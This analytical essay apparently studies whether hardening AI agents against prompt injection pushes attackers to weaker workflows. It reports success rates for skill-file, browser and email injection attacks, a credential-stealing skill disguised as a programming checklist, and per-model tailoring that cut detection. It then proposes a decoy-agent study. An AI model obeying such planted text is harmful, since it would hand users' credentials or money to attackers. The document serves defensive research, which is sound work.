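| Where the text is | On a page the agent visits for the user's task | In a file the user loads as instructions |
| Who decides whether an attack worked | Software that looks for particular text and actions | A language model that reads the transcript |

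The language model that judged the skill attacks was also one of the five targets, and attacks on it had the lowest recorded success rate, 26 per cent. This may be because it is the safest of the five or because it judged its own behaviour leniently. A single domain supplied 91 per cent of the undefended runs, so the average of 50.5 per cent does not describe skill files in general.

The fairest comparison uses only the two models included in both tests. In Saban's results, skill-file attacks succeeded in 227 of 340 runs against GPT-5.4. Against Sonnet 4.6, a text that hid the theft in a long checklist of legitimate programming steps worked in all 40 runs, while two other texts failed in all 80 of theirs. Sonnet's weakness may therefore be fairly narrow, and Anthropic might be able to remove it by training on similar texts.

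No attack succeeded in the 140 browser runs, but the true success rate could be as high as 2.6 per cent, and four of the runs apparently contained no attack. Saban wrote the attacks by hand from published descriptions and warns that optimised ones would do better, although a small automated search also failed in all 100 attempts. In a separate test with hostile text in emails and chat messages, the same two models took a step towards the attacker's goal in 5 of 20 runs.

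Saban anticipates the objection that users choose to load a skill but not to read a hostile page. He replies that in both cases an innocent user makes a harmless request and a stranger has written text to override it. This is a good argument against assuming that a model is safe in general because it is safe in a browser. It is less convincing as a comparison of attackers' opportunities, because a skill's author has to persuade someone to install it, while the shopping agent finds the hostile review by itself.

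In the public competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often against coding agents (2.5 per cent of attempts) than against agents that operate a screen (3.1 per cent) or call other tools (4.8 per cent). In the coding scenarios, the planted text was in places like comments and configuration files. The weak point in Saban's tests seems to be the skill file rather than coding itself.

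All this gives attackers a reason to move to less defended workflows, but it isn't evidence that any have. The ClawHub attackers were active months before Saban published the comparison.

### Whether attackers have to move at all

Car thieves switched targets most readily when they wanted money, could tell which cars were protected and had similar cars to choose from. Fraudsters who target agents also want money, while pranksters and site owners fighting scrapers mostly have other motives.

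Whether an attacker has a close substitute for a defended agent workflow depends on what they sell. Someone who steals programmers' credentials can use a poisoned package or a poisoned skill, since both provide credentials. Someone who posts a hostile kettle review wants small payments from shoppers, so a skill marketplace full of programmers is a poor substitute. For that attacker, the closest substitute may be deceiving human shoppers directly. Deceiving people still works well, as Proofpoint noted, so a fraudster who gives up on agents could easily return to ordinary scams. A study that counted only attacks on agents would miss that shift.

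Attackers can easily find another victim where publishing is free, as it was on ClawHub, but recognising a weak one is harder. The kettle reviewer cannot tell which agents will read the page. Someone who runs an entire site sometimes can, because some agents identify themselves, and a skill's author at least knows which marketplace the skill is for. Bhatti and Vaddina used Saban's data to simulate an attacker who knows which model is reading and picks the best available text for it. The average success rate rose from 70 to 81 per cent, but in some closer comparisons the gain was only one to four points. Tailoring the text had a clearer effect on detection. GPT-5.4 remarked on the suspicious text in 22.6 per cent of comparable runs with the standard attack but only 3.0 per cent with the tailored one.

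The public competition provides limited evidence on whether attackers move to weaker targets. Participants could switch freely between models whose names were hidden, and they could see how each model responded. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 people, and weaker models did not clearly attract more. However, the weakest model received 19,600 attempts and the strongest received 12,000, so some people may have stayed longer where they were succeeding. The competition's prizes and rules could also have influenced these choices, and criminals have different incentives.

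An attacker who plants text for every passing agent may not need to choose targets. A car thief who wants one car tonight takes another if the first has a lock, but planted text already reaches every agent that reads the page. In the earlier worked example, the mass campaign fooled 100 of the 10,000 agents it reached. If half the agents become immune, the attacker loses half the income but still makes a profit. The other half still contains 50 victims, the same number as before, so no crime has been displaced onto them.

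Displacement would begin only if the attacker did something extra to recover the lost income, such as planting text on more pages. That is quite possible, because each additional page costs little. But the attacker could have done the same before the defence arrived, when doing so was twice as profitable. An attacker who was already planting as much text as seemed worthwhile has less reason to plant more when each page earns less.

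Some weaknesses affect several agents at once, so an attacker does not have to choose between them. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that researchers disclosed in September 2026. Coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Google did not check that downloaded plugin code matched the version a marketplace had approved. This is an ordinary software flaw rather than prompt injection, but an attacker who exploited it could have reached users of all four companies' agents.

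### How protection could spread

When a developer retrains a model to resist attacks, it also helps protect companies that have built their own agents on the model and taken no other security measures. But Saban's results suggest that this protection does not extend to every workflow. On Anthropic's own browser test, the attack success rate fell from 49.36 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, yet an attack using one skill file succeeded against the newer model every time.

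Shared detection can protect agents that have no defences of their own. If one well-guarded agent reports the hostile kettle review and the marketplace deletes it, undefended agents are as safe from that review as well-guarded ones. Similarly, once a registry removes a malicious skill, careless users can no longer install it from there.

Hardening most agents could also make a campaign unprofitable. The mass campaign needs 700 vulnerable agents to break even, so if more than 93 per cent of the 10,000 were immune, a rational attacker would stop, which would also spare the agents that were still vulnerable. An attacker who doesn't know how many agents are immune might stop sooner. Hidden Lojack transmitters created this kind of doubt among American car thieves, but doubt alone would probably deter attackers less, because a wrong guess about an agent usually loses them one attempt, while a car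 thief could go to prison.

### A study that could measure displacement

Researchers could use decoy agents to find out whether attackers move to less defended workflows. A decoy would run real agent software with an invented owner, a mailbox of invented emails and a payment card that the bank blocks. Some decoys would have strong defences and others weak ones. They would read real pages and emails, and record every planted instruction and what they did in response.

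Decoys alone could not cause displacement, because attackers would hardly notice a few hundred hardened agents among millions. A large developer would have to introduce a real defence in stages, with the decoys there to measure the effects. Suppose a company releases a new safeguard for its shopping agent in one country at a time, in random order. This gives three groups to compare:

- Hardened workflows (A): decoys that use the company's agent in countries that have the safeguard.
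- Unhardened workflows (B): decoys that use other companies' weaker shopping agents in the same countries.
- Control workflows (C): decoys in countries that are still waiting.

Bowers and Johnson's displacement quotient compares the change in successful attacks on the weaker agents with the change for the hardened ones, both relative to the control. The figures below are invented.

| Successful attacks | Before | After, if the control is steady | After, if the control grows |
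|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened (A) | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Unhardened (B) | 200 | 260 | 260 |
| Control (C) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Quotient | | −0.5 | 0 |

Attacks on the weaker agents rise by 60 in both cases. If attacks in the waiting countries, which serve as the control, stay steady, the quotient suggests that displacement cancelled half of the benefit. If they also rise by 30 per cent, the 60 extra attacks reflect general growth and there is no sign of displacement. The evidence from coding agents and ClawHub has no such control, so we cannot tell from it which attackers moved and which arrived with the new users.

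The researchers would also need to recognise attackers when they reappear, for example by their payment accounts, web domains or distinctive wording. With this information and the counts, they could distinguish several outcomes.

| Result after the safeguard arrives | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Attacks on weaker agents rise relative to the control, and the attackers previously targeted the hardened agent | Displacement |
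| Attacks on weaker agents rise relative to the control, but the attackers are new | Weak evidence of displacement, since newcomers may have other reasons |
| The same attackers return to the hardened agent with new texts | Adaptation |
| Attacks on weaker agents follow the control | Neither displacement nor diffusion |
| Attacks on weaker agents fall relative to the control | Diffusion of benefits |

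It would be strong evidence of displacement if attacks on less defended workflows rose in each country after the safeguard was introduced there, but a rise that began earlier would count against it. The company could also announce the safeguard in only half the countries. If displacement depends on attackers knowing about a defence, more of them should move to other workflows in those countries.

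This would be difficult because attacks are rare. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, decoys that visited a million random sites would encounter planted text on about 11 of them. The researchers would have to send decoys to places where attackers are active, such as marketplaces with open reviews, and leave the decoys' email addresses where spammers would collect them. Attackers might also move between countries, which would add displaced attacks to the control and make displacement look smaller than it was. Attackers could also identify the decoys by their blocked payments.

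An easier study could start from the skills that vanished from ClawHub between April and July 2026. Researchers who kept copies of them could search other marketplaces for the same code, server addresses and wallet addresses, and check when each match first appeared. Matches that appeared only after the removals would suggest that the publishers had moved, while matches from April or earlier would show that they were already using several marketplaces.
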